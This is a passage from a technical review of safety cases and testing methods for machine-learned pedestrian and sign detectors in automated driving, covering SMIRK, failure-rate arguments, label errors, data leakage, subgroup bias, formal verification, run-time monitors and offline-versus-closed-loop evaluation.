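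The detector is YOLOv5s, a small, publicly available network with about 7.5 million parameters. The model that checks for unfamiliar input is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the input lies outside the training distribution. SMIRK rejects a detection when this difference exceeds a threshold, and then rejects the same object in all later images. The check was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK skips it for objects less than 10 metres away.

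#### What the tests found

Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on the verification data.

| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with the check |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |
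| Position error of at most 50 cm within 80 m | At most 12.8 cm for the tested component | |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections, which Borg and colleagues treat as a reason for adding the check. They conclude that the complete component meets every requirement. However, their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while their results tables use a limit of 3%. The complete component's rate is 2.3%, so it meets the limit in the tables but not the written requirement.

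The check, meant to prevent ghost braking, caused most of the misses. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Across all distances, it discarded 2,762 correct detections, of which 2,546 were of the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. The autoencoder was trained on three adults in casual and office clothes, so it probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar.

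Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. An average detection score does not show such persistent misses. The construction worker also appeared in four test scenarios for the complete system, and the testers ran each one twice, the second time with small random changes. The car braked every time, but eight runs are unlikely to reveal an error that affects about 4% of his images.

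The system is also weak at detecting people at the edge of the camera's view. The detector alone found 84% of them, and adding the check reduced this to 78%. These people were cut off only by the edge of the picture. The ODD contains no parked cars, so nobody tested the detector on pedestrians half hidden behind one.

To test the complete system, Borg and colleagues selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car started braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It hit one pedestrian at 11 km/h after starting at 40 km/h. It hit another, who ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, at almost its original speed of 58 km/h. Both runs still counted as passes, because the test only required the car to start braking.

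In the second collision, the car and the runner would have met after about a second, and full braking for most of that time should have slowed the car noticeably. The tests recorded no delay between the radar's first warning and the brake command. But that measurement starts with the warning, so it would not reveal a warning that came too late, and neither would a component test of the detector.

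#### What the simulator leaves out

The simulator generates the labels from each pedestrian's known position, so they contain almost no human error. The scenery hardly changes apart from moving clouds. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this particularly limits the examples of things that are not pedestrians, because nothing appears on the road unless a script puts it there. The car never braked unnecessarily in 13 scenarios with simple shapes, or when the testers repeated them with small random changes. These tests provide little evidence of how it would respond to deer, road signs or plastic bags.

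The radar evidence is also limited, because all the simulated pedestrians have the same radar signature and all the shapes share another, simpler one. Members of the SMIRK team had earlier found that similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in different simulators. The team did not systematically analyse how the safety case would apply to a real car, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most. They also state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

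Even this narrow task required 34 documents, datasets and other items of evidence. The industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in any way that might suggest liability, and the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. A company preparing a safety case for a regulator cannot remove that record, because an assessor may need to know who made a decision and why.

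### Working through a list of known weaknesses

AMLAS organises a safety case by the steps of development. A developer can instead start from a list of AI safety concerns, which are known weaknesses of learned components. The list may include errors on unfamiliar input, sensitivity to small changes in an image, unreliable confidence scores and decisions that engineers cannot explain. For each concern, the developer chooses a countermeasure, tests whether it works and adds the result to the case.

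The German research project KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") took this approach to pedestrian detection. Its researchers first wrote requirements as contracts, under which the detector must achieve a stated performance if the camera image has a stated quality. Another part of the vehicle then checks the detector's results over time and compares them with radar and lidar data.

They sorted the evidence for such a contract into four kinds:

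- direct measurements of how often the detector fails;
- tests for particular weaknesses, such as a loss of performance in rain;
- evidence that measures taken during development work, such as better coverage of the data;
- evidence that measures taken while driving work, such as a monitor for unfamiliar input.

The researchers argued that direct measurement is enough only in trivial cases, because nobody can test a large and representative enough sample of the open road. The other kinds of evidence have to support the inference from the tested images to all the images the car may encounter.

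The project brought four roles together to produce the evidence. A method developer builds a countermeasure, a data engineer prepares the dataset, a test engineer designs a test of how well the countermeasure works, and a safety engineer judges whether the result supports the claim. If the countermeasure fails the test, the team combines it with others or chooses a new one. The team may also change the detector's requirements or the design of the vehicle around it.

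One of the project's tools can reveal a weakness that an average would hide. It plotted the height of each pedestrian in an image against how closely the detector's output matched that person's true outline. Larger figures generally had better matches, but some had poor ones. When an analyst looked at the images behind those points, some of the "pedestrians" were riding bicycles. The analyst could then test whether the detector handles cyclists badly. But under Czarnecki and Salay's definition a rider is not a pedestrian, so the developer has to settle whether the specification counts riders as pedestrians before deciding to retrain the model or correct the labels.

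The project's researchers concluded that a convincing safety case is possible, but only if the vehicle's design explicitly accounts for the detector's weaknesses and the developer can determine the remaining failures with enough confidence. They left open how much remaining risk society and the law should accept, and how to weigh numerical against qualitative evidence.

Nobody can show that a list of concerns is complete, so a developer may address every item and still overlook a concern that causes a crash. It is also hard to tell when a countermeasure is sufficient. For example, some developers measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate, but no experience or data show what share would make a pedestrian detector safe. Borg and colleagues report that Willers and colleagues, who compiled one such list for automotive perception, also treat it as an open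 question when a safety case has covered a concern sufficiently.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) raises a related objection, that a 2021 paper from KI Absicherung by Mock and colleagues describes measures for development, testing and operation but does not detail how their results enter the safety argument. For example, ten successful countermeasures do not show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand without an explanation of how the ten results combine.

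### A failure target and reasonable effort

Kläs and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, propose two separate arguments. The first is that the component's failure probability is below a fixed target. The second is that the developer has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that further measures would cost too much for the safety they add.

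Arguing that a component meets a safety target and arguing that its developer has done everything reasonable to reduce risk each cover a gap in the other. Suppose the best available sign detector misses one stop sign in 200. Its developer may have done everything reasonable, but a driverless car that relied on that detector alone would still regularly miss stop signs. A developer may also meet an undemanding target while ignoring a cheap improvement that would prevent further injuries.

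The two lines of argument use different evidence. The choice of network and the search for weaknesses during development support the ALARP claim, but they don't show that the component meets the target, because the developer has been adjusting the model to the same data. Tests on fresh data support the claim that it meets the target but do not themselves improve the model. The specification and the safeguards used while driving support both lines.

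#### The formula, with stop signs

To combine the evidence for the target, Kläs and colleagues use a component that looks for stop signs in images from German public roads. A dangerous failure occurs when it misses a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. In simplified notation, their upper limit on the probability of such a failure is

t(1 − s − d) + s(1 − e)

Here t is the upper bound that testing gives on the miss rate, and d is the share of misses that a run-time monitor catches. Similarly, s is the share of use outside the conditions the developer designed the component for, for example after the car has crossed into France, and e is the share of that use that the car detects. The formula assumes that all undetected use outside those conditions ends in a dangerous failure, because no representative test of such use is possible.

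The target is a failure probability of at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence in the statistical results. The table shows the highest value of t that still meets the target as the argument accounts for more of what happens in practice. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

| What the argument includes | Highest permitted bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% |
| Also 0.05% of use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% |
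| Also a monitor that catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Also a location check that detects about half of the out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
| Also wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images | 0.15% |

In the first row, the developer tests the component on 100,000 images that contain stop signs. The number of misses must be below 149. This limit is well under 200, or 0.2% of the images, because a component with a true miss rate above 0.2% could have fewer than 200 misses by chance.

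Kläs and colleagues subtract the 0.1% in the last row directly from the permitted rate because they assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a dangerous miss. If 0.25% of the images had wrong labels, nothing would remain of the permitted rate, and even a test without a single miss could not meet the target. The developer would learn more from checking the labels than from improving the network.

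The monitor's benefit is also harder to prove than it appears from the table. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but the sample is so small that the developer can claim a catch rate of only 30% with the required confidence. A better detector would leave fewer misses for testing the monitor. If it missed only 64 signs and the monitor caught the same proportion, the developer could claim only about 20%.

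#### Where the formula stops

The formula omits the probability that a monitor discards a correct detection. This doesn't matter in the stop-sign example, where a monitor can only help because its warning makes the vehicle slow down or switch to another source of information. In SMIRK, however, a rejection means that the car does not brake, so a developer would have to add this probability to the formula. Discarding correct detections was the larger effect in SMIRK's verification data.

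Kläs and colleagues are also more cautious about relying on the detection of unfamiliar input. A developer can estimate how often satellite positioning detects that a car has left Germany, but not how often a general method detects unfamiliar input, because nobody has a representative sample of everything that differs from the training data. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend general methods as a last line of defence and consider it questionable to include their benefit in the calculation. By this standard, SMIRK's perfect record against four simple shapes could not support a claimed rate of ghost braking on real roads.

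The test statistics also need many independent images. If 100,000 pictures show 2,000 stop signs from 50 angles each, the component may miss a sign with an unusual sticker 50 times for the same reason, and the pictures carry much less information than 100,000 independent ones would. Kläs and colleagues list correlated and biased data among the threats to their result, but include only labelling errors in the formula. In 2022 they still planned to try the method on real applications.

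### Doubt about the argument itself

A complete set of documents can still contain a weak argument. Argument patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can have dangerous results. An author can fill in a pattern's blanks with a dataset, a test and a result without checking whether data from three people is enough to train a detector, or whether the test measured what the requirement meant.

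SMIRK's reported accuracy of 96.1% is easy to misread. Borg and colleagues divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images within 80 metres, including those that contained no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. A reader who took the figure to mean that the detector missed 3.9% of pedestrians would overstate the miss rate by a factor of almost 30. This definition made the detector look worse than it was, but an assessor could as easily overlook one that made it look better.

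One proposed remedy is to argue separately for confidence in each important step. GSN has a symbol for this, the assurance claim point, which an author can attach to a link in the diagram. In the main argument, the author might claim that the detector misses less than 0.2% of pedestrians, citing a test that found a lower rate. In the attached argument, the author would then explain why the test images represent the road, the labels are reliable and the sample is large enough. This makes doubts about the evidence visible, but the author may give them as little thought as the main argument.

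Independent review is another remedy, and SMIRK provides a small test of it. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements and the data specification separately, then met to compare findings. The inspection added two requirements, that the detector work regardless of a pedestrian's size and appearance. But the two formal inspections covered only those two documents. The conflict between the 1% limit for sequences and the 3% limit appears when a reader compares the requirements with the test results, so inspecting the requirements alone could not have found it.

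The project also used the reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems they had missed, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. If they worked independently, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. Like sensor redundancy, the method depends on independence. If both reviewers share a mistaken idea of what the detector should do, neither will report the resulting problems, and the estimate will be too low.

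Publishing the evidence lets outsiders look for problems the reviewers missed. Borg and colleagues reported results for separate groups, with and without the check, so readers can find the rejected construction worker in the counts. An assessor told only that the component passed overall would have had no reason to ask about work clothes. Outsiders cannot check Abbaspour and colleagues' example under the newer ISO/PAS 8800 in this way, because its numbers are illustrative.

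Data from the road can later test the assumptions in the safety case, some of which become less accurate over time. Kläs and colleagues expect the share of use outside the intended conditions to grow as road users, buildings and signs change. Without monitors, a detector with a tested bound of 0.15% just meets the 0.2% target if that share is 0.05%. If the share rises to 0.1%, the permitted bound falls to 0.1%, and the same detector with unchanged software no longer meets the target.

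## Experiments on methods for testing and monitoring learned components

SMIRK's safety case relied on tests of its data, its detector and its input check. Researchers have tried these and other methods on public datasets and freely available models. Their experiments show how a method can mislead a developer and by how much, but not how well the detector in any production car performs.

### Combinations of conditions

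To check that test data cover the ODD, a developer lists the conditions that affect perception and the values each can take. Suppose the list has three types of lighting, four types of weather, light or dark clothing, three degrees of concealment and four distances. This gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 288 combinations, and each added condition multiplies the number.

Developers can reduce the work by covering every pair of values, as SMIRK's testers did. Here, 16 well-chosen combinations are enough, because each one contains ten pairs. But a set that includes dark clothing in rain, dark clothing at night and rain at night may not include all three together. Covering every group of three values takes at least 48 combinations.

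Real data become scarce when a test combines several conditions. Li, Chen and colleagues labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians in four sets of street images for *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023; final version 2025). Only 591 were children, and the published percentages imply that 71 of these appeared at night. Even if a detector found all 71, its true miss rate for children at night could still be as high as about 4% by the 3/n bound.

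The conditions can also be hard to record. The same researchers sorted 5,933 images by weather and found 277 with rain and 3,800 without. People could not tell what the weather was in the other 1,856, almost a third of the total. A coverage table built from such data would have many uncertain entries and would leave out any condition nobody had thought to list.

### Missing and misplaced labels

A test counts a pedestrian as missed only if a labeller marked that pedestrian. When the labeller overlooks someone, the test records no error if the detector also misses that person, and a false detection if the detector finds them.

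Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 images from KITTI, the dataset Salay and colleagues used for their stopped-car calculation. Several people marked every human they could find. Groups of 11 then judged whether each marked object was a real human and what the person was doing, and their answers were used to estimate the probability that each object was a pedestrian. The original data had 896 pedestrian labels. The recheck found 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 with badly placed boxes.

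These counts depend on which people should have been labelled. They leave out people less than 25 pixels tall and those in "don't care" regions, which KITTI's makers marked as containing unlabelled objects. Including everyone raises the number of missing pedestrians to 683. Counting only clear cases at least 40 pixels tall lowers it to 42, but even those would make up about 4.5% of all pedestrians once added to the original labels. In the stop-sign argument of Kläs and colleagues, wrong labels on 0.25% of the images were enough to use up the whole permitted miss rate.

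Software can help find such errors. A detector processes the images, and people review the places where its output disagrees with the labels. In one comparison, two detectors led reviewers to at most 186 and 260 of 330 errors. When the test included smaller people, up to 66% of the errors were missed. The method cannot reveal a person whom both the labeller and the detector overlooked, which is the most important error to find for a safety case. Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality review introduced more errors than it removed.

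The group then relabeled four datasets, two of which contain street scenes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) report in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* that the new labels dramatically changed some detectors' scores on KITTI. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones.

| Detector | Original KITTI labels | New labels |
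|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L, trained on KITTI | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L, trained on KITTI | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO, general-purpose | 29.2 | 39.4 |

The paper calls the ranking of detectors largely stable, but on KITTI the general-purpose model moved from far behind to first place. This is probably partly because objects in the "don't care" regions were counted, which the models trained on KITTI were not trained to report. A developer therefore has to decide which objects the component must detect before counting wrong labels.

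On Cityscapes, another set of street images, the best method for finding label errors simply took the detector's outputs that matched no label and ranked them by confidence. At the method's best setting, 28% of the places it flagged contained a real error, and reviewers who checked them all would have found 44% of the errors. Three methods designed to find label errors did worse. Earlier studies had tested such methods mainly on errors that researchers had planted.

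### Test scenes the model already knows

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model or its developers before the test. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which consecutive frames of one video are split between the training and test sets. A model trained on one frame has practically seen the other, even though the images are not identical. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) adds two less obvious routes: recording both sets in the same parts of a city, and evaluating successive models on the same test set.

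*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that developers can search for near-duplicate images with perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar images. This search may not match two pictures of the same junction taken months apart. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that more than 80% of the evaluation samples in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, lay within 5 metres of a training sample. Some models that draw a road map from sensor data lost more than 45 points of average precision when trained and tested on separate streets.

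In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured how testing near training locations affects the results of recent end-to-end models. They used NAVSIMv1, a benchmark of recorded drives in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore that scores each planned path from 0 to 100. In its usual split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They cut this to 0.2% by assigning separate regions of each city to training and testing. They trained each model once on each split, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, though the version trained on the usual split might have seen the same places in other drives.

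| Model | Usual split | Separate regions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP, without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP plans only from the car's own motion, so it cannot recognise a place. The points it lost roughly measure the other differences between the two training sets, leaving about 2 to 5 points attributable to memory of places. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot and 0.7 elsewhere. The share of its scenes that scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, so most of the modest change in its average score came from paths that failed completely.

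In earlier work, Löwens and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of DrivoR's training data and found no loss in performance on a benchmark that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. But when Poh and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data for DiffusionDrive and LTF, both models lost about 11 points on recorded scenes from the city. The models and scenes differed between the studies, so both results can be right.

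Whether such memory is a flaw depends on the claim being tested. Remembering junctions may help a driverless taxi that serves one district, because it passes the same ones every day. The usual score would then overstate only how well the car copes with a new district, or with a familiar junction after roadworks. Taking training and test data from separate regions also doesn't guarantee that the data are independent, because streets in the same city share road markings and weather.

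### Misses by group of pedestrian

A subgroup test divides the pedestrians in the test data by some attribute and compares the miss rates. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that detectors did worse on children. Li and colleagues later repeated the comparison with eight newer detectors and four datasets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements.

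| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset pairs. Better detectors did not have more equal miss rates across the groups. Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, while PRNet, which was much worse overall, missed them 1.4 times as often.

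The average gap of 20 percentage points also understates the problem, since the gap was 22 points by day and 25 at night. The detectors missed more people of every age at night, when about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appeared. The night images therefore raised the adults' combined miss rate more than the children's, which narrowed the combined gap. An assessor should compare groups under the same conditions.

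The detectors missed women and men about equally by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The average difference between people with lighter and darker skin was not significant.

Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels. If so, the detector may treat a child like an adult who is farther away. That would not make the result less dangerous, because the child is closer and the car still needs the same distance to stop.

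They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, which excludes pedestrians between parked cars. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that case. They tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset records which way each person faces and which of 17 body points are hidden.

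The average miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points for a point on the head. These figures do not isolate the effect of one joint, since a parked car usually hides hips, knees and ankles together. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than those facing the camera (by 3.0 points) or facing away (by 6.3 points). A person stepping out between parked cars is likely to be both side-on and hidden below the waist.

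All these rates depend on the confidence threshold that the developer chooses. A detector gives each output a confidence score, and outputs below the threshold are discarded. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the largest YOLOv12 model missed 5.5% of pedestrians when every output was kept, 18.9% at a threshold of 0.25 and 51.3% at 0.75. At a lower threshold, a detector finds more pedestrians but also makes more false detections, so a miss rate means little without the false-detection rate at the same threshold.

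*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues for grouping pedestrians by danger and scoring those near the vehicle separately. This fits the requirement derived from stopping distance better than an average over all distances does. Even if miss rates were low and equal in every tested group, the detector might still miss the same person in frame after frame, or do badly on a group that nobody labeled, such as people carrying large boxes.

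### Neuron coverage

Subgroup tests depend on people choosing the groups. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which is meant to measure how complete a test is from activity inside the network instead. A network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every image. The tester chooses a threshold and counts a neuron as covered if its number exceeds the threshold for at least one test image.

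Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Tests can't expose a mistake in a line they never run. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network because almost any image runs the same lines of code. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in a standard dataset covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Later researchers made the measure finer. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a version that divides the range of values each neuron produced on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

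The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage fails because a neuron has no task of its own that a test could check. If one neuron responds to upright shapes and another to dark patches, pictures of lamp posts and black cars would cover both, even if the test contained no pedestrians.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues took programs that alter images to make a network fail, and added a term that rewarded the programs for raising neuron coverage. As coverage rose, the resulting images exposed fewer errors, looked less natural and led to a less balanced mix of predicted classes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported that coverage was only weakly related to robustness.

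*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still introduces coverage by analogy with program code. Low coverage may show a developer that the test images are too similar, but the 2020 experiments give an assessor good reason not to accept high coverage as evidence that a detector finds pedestrians.

### Weather, blur and deliberate changes

In a robustness test, engineers add increasing amounts of blur, fog or rain to labelled images and record the component's miss rate at each level. The original labels still apply because the pedestrians in the images are still there. The resulting curve shows how much disturbance the component tolerates, and the developer can compare it with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD).

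Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested YOLOv4, an older public detector, in a driving simulator. They required the detector to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. In 100 ordinary runs with clear visibility, the detector was 99% reliable. In 100 runs with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians, it violated the requirement 31 times.

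The testers designed the runs to be difficult, so the 31% is not a failure rate for bad weather. Simulated rain also may not affect a camera as real rain does. Li and colleagues avoided artificially altered images for a similar reason, but few of the real images they used showed rain. A test can offer either precise control over the disturbance or realistic images, so a developer usually needs some tests of each kind.

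Unlike natural disturbances, deliberate perturbations are chosen to exploit the detector's weaknesses. Someone searches for a change to the image, often one too small for a person to notice, that makes the detector fail. If δ is the change and ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel, the goal is to find a δ with every entry between −ε and ε that removes the detection. A detector may withstand thousands of random changes of that size and still fail under one found by searching. A better search might succeed where an earlier one failed, so only a proof can rule out every such change.

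### Formal verification

Formal verification can prove that a network has a precisely stated property. For example, a tiny network might compute the score 2 × max(0, a − b) from the brightness of two pixels and report a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the score is 1.0. If each brightness may change by up to 0.1, a − b stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so the score stays between 0.6 and 1.4. The network therefore reports a pedestrian for all of the infinitely many images in this range.

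Larger networks are hard to verify because each unit of the form max(0, z) behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether z is positive. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations, and the verification software has to rule out most of them without checking each one. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks this size in an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and about 13,000 adjustable weights, whereas SMIRK's small pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million parameters.

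*A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 assessment that formal methods for neural networks still lacked a solid scientific basis. Verification software can now handle larger networks, mostly for small changes around a given image. But Yang and Wang still see obstacles in the size of production models and the limited range of properties that engineers can express.

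The second obstacle is that nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Engineers would need that definition to prove that a detector misses no pedestrian, and even unlimited computing power would not provide it. For the aircraft system, by contrast, they could write a property directly in terms of distance and speed.

Yang and Wang show how far an engineer can get. They replace "detect pedestrians reliably" with a formula:

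G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) ⇒ F₀₋₀.₁(confidence > 0.8))

Here G means "always" and F₀₋₀.₁ means "at some point within 0.1 seconds". The formula requires the detector's confidence to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away. It specifies the distance, time limit and confidence, but still leaves "pedestrian" undefined. The pedestrians' true positions are available in a simulator, whereas a car on the road has to rely on its own perception to locate them.

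Engineers can prove that small changes to a particular labelled image will not stop the learned component from detecting a pedestrian in it. Each proof covers only images very similar to the original. Even with ten thousand such proofs, a new pedestrian in a different coat on a different street will produce an image far outside what they cover.

### Monitors and their false alarms

Since no test or proof covers every image, developers also add run-time monitors, which check a component while the car is driving. One type, used in SMIRK, raises an alarm when an image differs from the training data by more than a threshold. In SMIRK, it removed 93% of the detector's false detections but also nearly 2% of the correct ones.

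A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more familiar ones, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside a false-alarm rate. Both rates depend on the test images. A monitor trained on daylight images can flag night scenes as unfamiliar and still miss an unusual trailer at noon.

Another type of monitor checks whether the component's outputs are consistent. Yang and Wang built one from their requirement that the detector stay confident about a nearby pedestrian in at least 90% of frames. In one simulated run, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 21 metres, and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a tracked pedestrian had disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area ahead.

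The monitor caught 29 of the 31 failures (94%) in the difficult runs and raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary ones. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang defined a failure by the same rule that the monitor checks, so the result mainly shows that the monitor applies that rule well. It does not show what share of all dangerous errors the rule covers.

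In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently and consistently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the detector must not label a pedestrian a statue, but applying it on the road would require already knowing which objects are pedestrians. The monitor would also have missed a person who first stepped out from between parked cars while the sun was blinding the camera, because the car would have had no earlier detection for comparison.

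Although there were no false alarms, Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs. At that rate, a taxi that had 60 such encounters with pedestrians in an hour would have about two false alarms.

Even a tiny error rate adds up when a monitor judges every frame. At ten frames per second, it makes 36,000 judgements an hour. If the detector fails dangerously in one frame in 100,000, or 0.36 times an hour, and the monitor catches 94% of these failures, it raises about 0.34 justified alarms an hour, in addition to any false ones.

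| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 48% |

Even if a monitor correctly classified 99.9% of harmless frames, more than 99% of its alarms would be false, because harmless frames are so much more common than dangerous ones. A car that braked hard at every alarm would do so 36 times an hour without cause and endanger the traffic behind it.

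The developer could make the monitor wait for three suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm. If false alarms in different frames were independent, a rate of 0.1% would fall to one in a billion. But a puddle that reflects the sky may trigger the monitor in every frame until the car has passed it, so the real improvement would be much smaller. Waiting for two more frames also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

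A milder response, such as slowing down slightly, makes more false alarms tolerable. The developer therefore has to set the threshold and the response together, based on the traffic, the braking distance and the monitor's error rates. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the lowest rate in the table, 0.001%, takes 300,000 frames without a false alarm. A car records that many in just over eight hours, but neighbouring frames are so alike that the developer would need far more driving, spread over the whole ODD.

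## Experiments comparing component tests with whole-vehicle tests

An assessor can rely on a component's test score only as far as it helps predict how the car will drive. Several research groups have checked whether it does by giving the same networks an offline test and a closed-loop test. Most used networks that turn camera images directly into a steering angle. No other software sets that angle, so the comparison should be simpler than for a pedestrian detector, whose output passes through prediction and planning before it affects the driving.

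### Steering error and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They varied the amount of training data, network depth and training method. They tested each network offline by comparing its steering angle with that of an expert program on recorded drives. They also tested each network in a closed loop, where it steered through 25 trips in a town and weather it had not trained on while the expert program controlled the speed.

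For the better half of the networks, the table shows how strongly several offline measures correlated with the share of trips completed. A value of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Offline measure | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error, with disturbances added to the recorded driving | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error, three cameras | 0.77 |
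| Mean absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of images with the wrong direction (left, straight or right) | 0.65 |
| Share of images with a large error relative to the correct angle | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the usual measure, mean squared error, accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success. Two networks had the same error of 0.0066 in the new town, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14.

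The two extra cameras faced 30 degrees to the left and right. The expert program mostly keeps the car in the middle of its lane, so the forward camera rarely records the view from a car that has drifted or turned too far. The side cameras provide such views. A network that steers well on them can probably correct its own mistakes, which may be why the correlation rises to 0.77.

Codevilla and colleagues also tested how well a developer could use error measures to choose between versions of a network. Choosing the version with the lowest mean squared error picked the one that drove best in 6 of 12 comparisons, while choosing by the relative error measure in the last row did so in 10.

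These correlations weaken on harder routes. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 driving models in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. Their driving score multiplied the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The correlation with this score was only 0.22 for the measure of wrong direction and 0.56 for the measure of relative error.

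The researchers proposed giving more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. They estimated the uncertainty by running each image through the network several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measuring how much the outputs varied. The weighted error reached a correlation of 0.69, or 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty by comparing several separately trained networks instead.

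The gain may be smaller in practice. Aich and colleagues optimised the new measure's weights, and some of the 82 models differed only because 10% to 30% of their units were switched off during the test. A developer usually chooses between two good versions that differ much less. In longer drives with a small physical car, the plain average error tracked the driving score better than the weighted one did.

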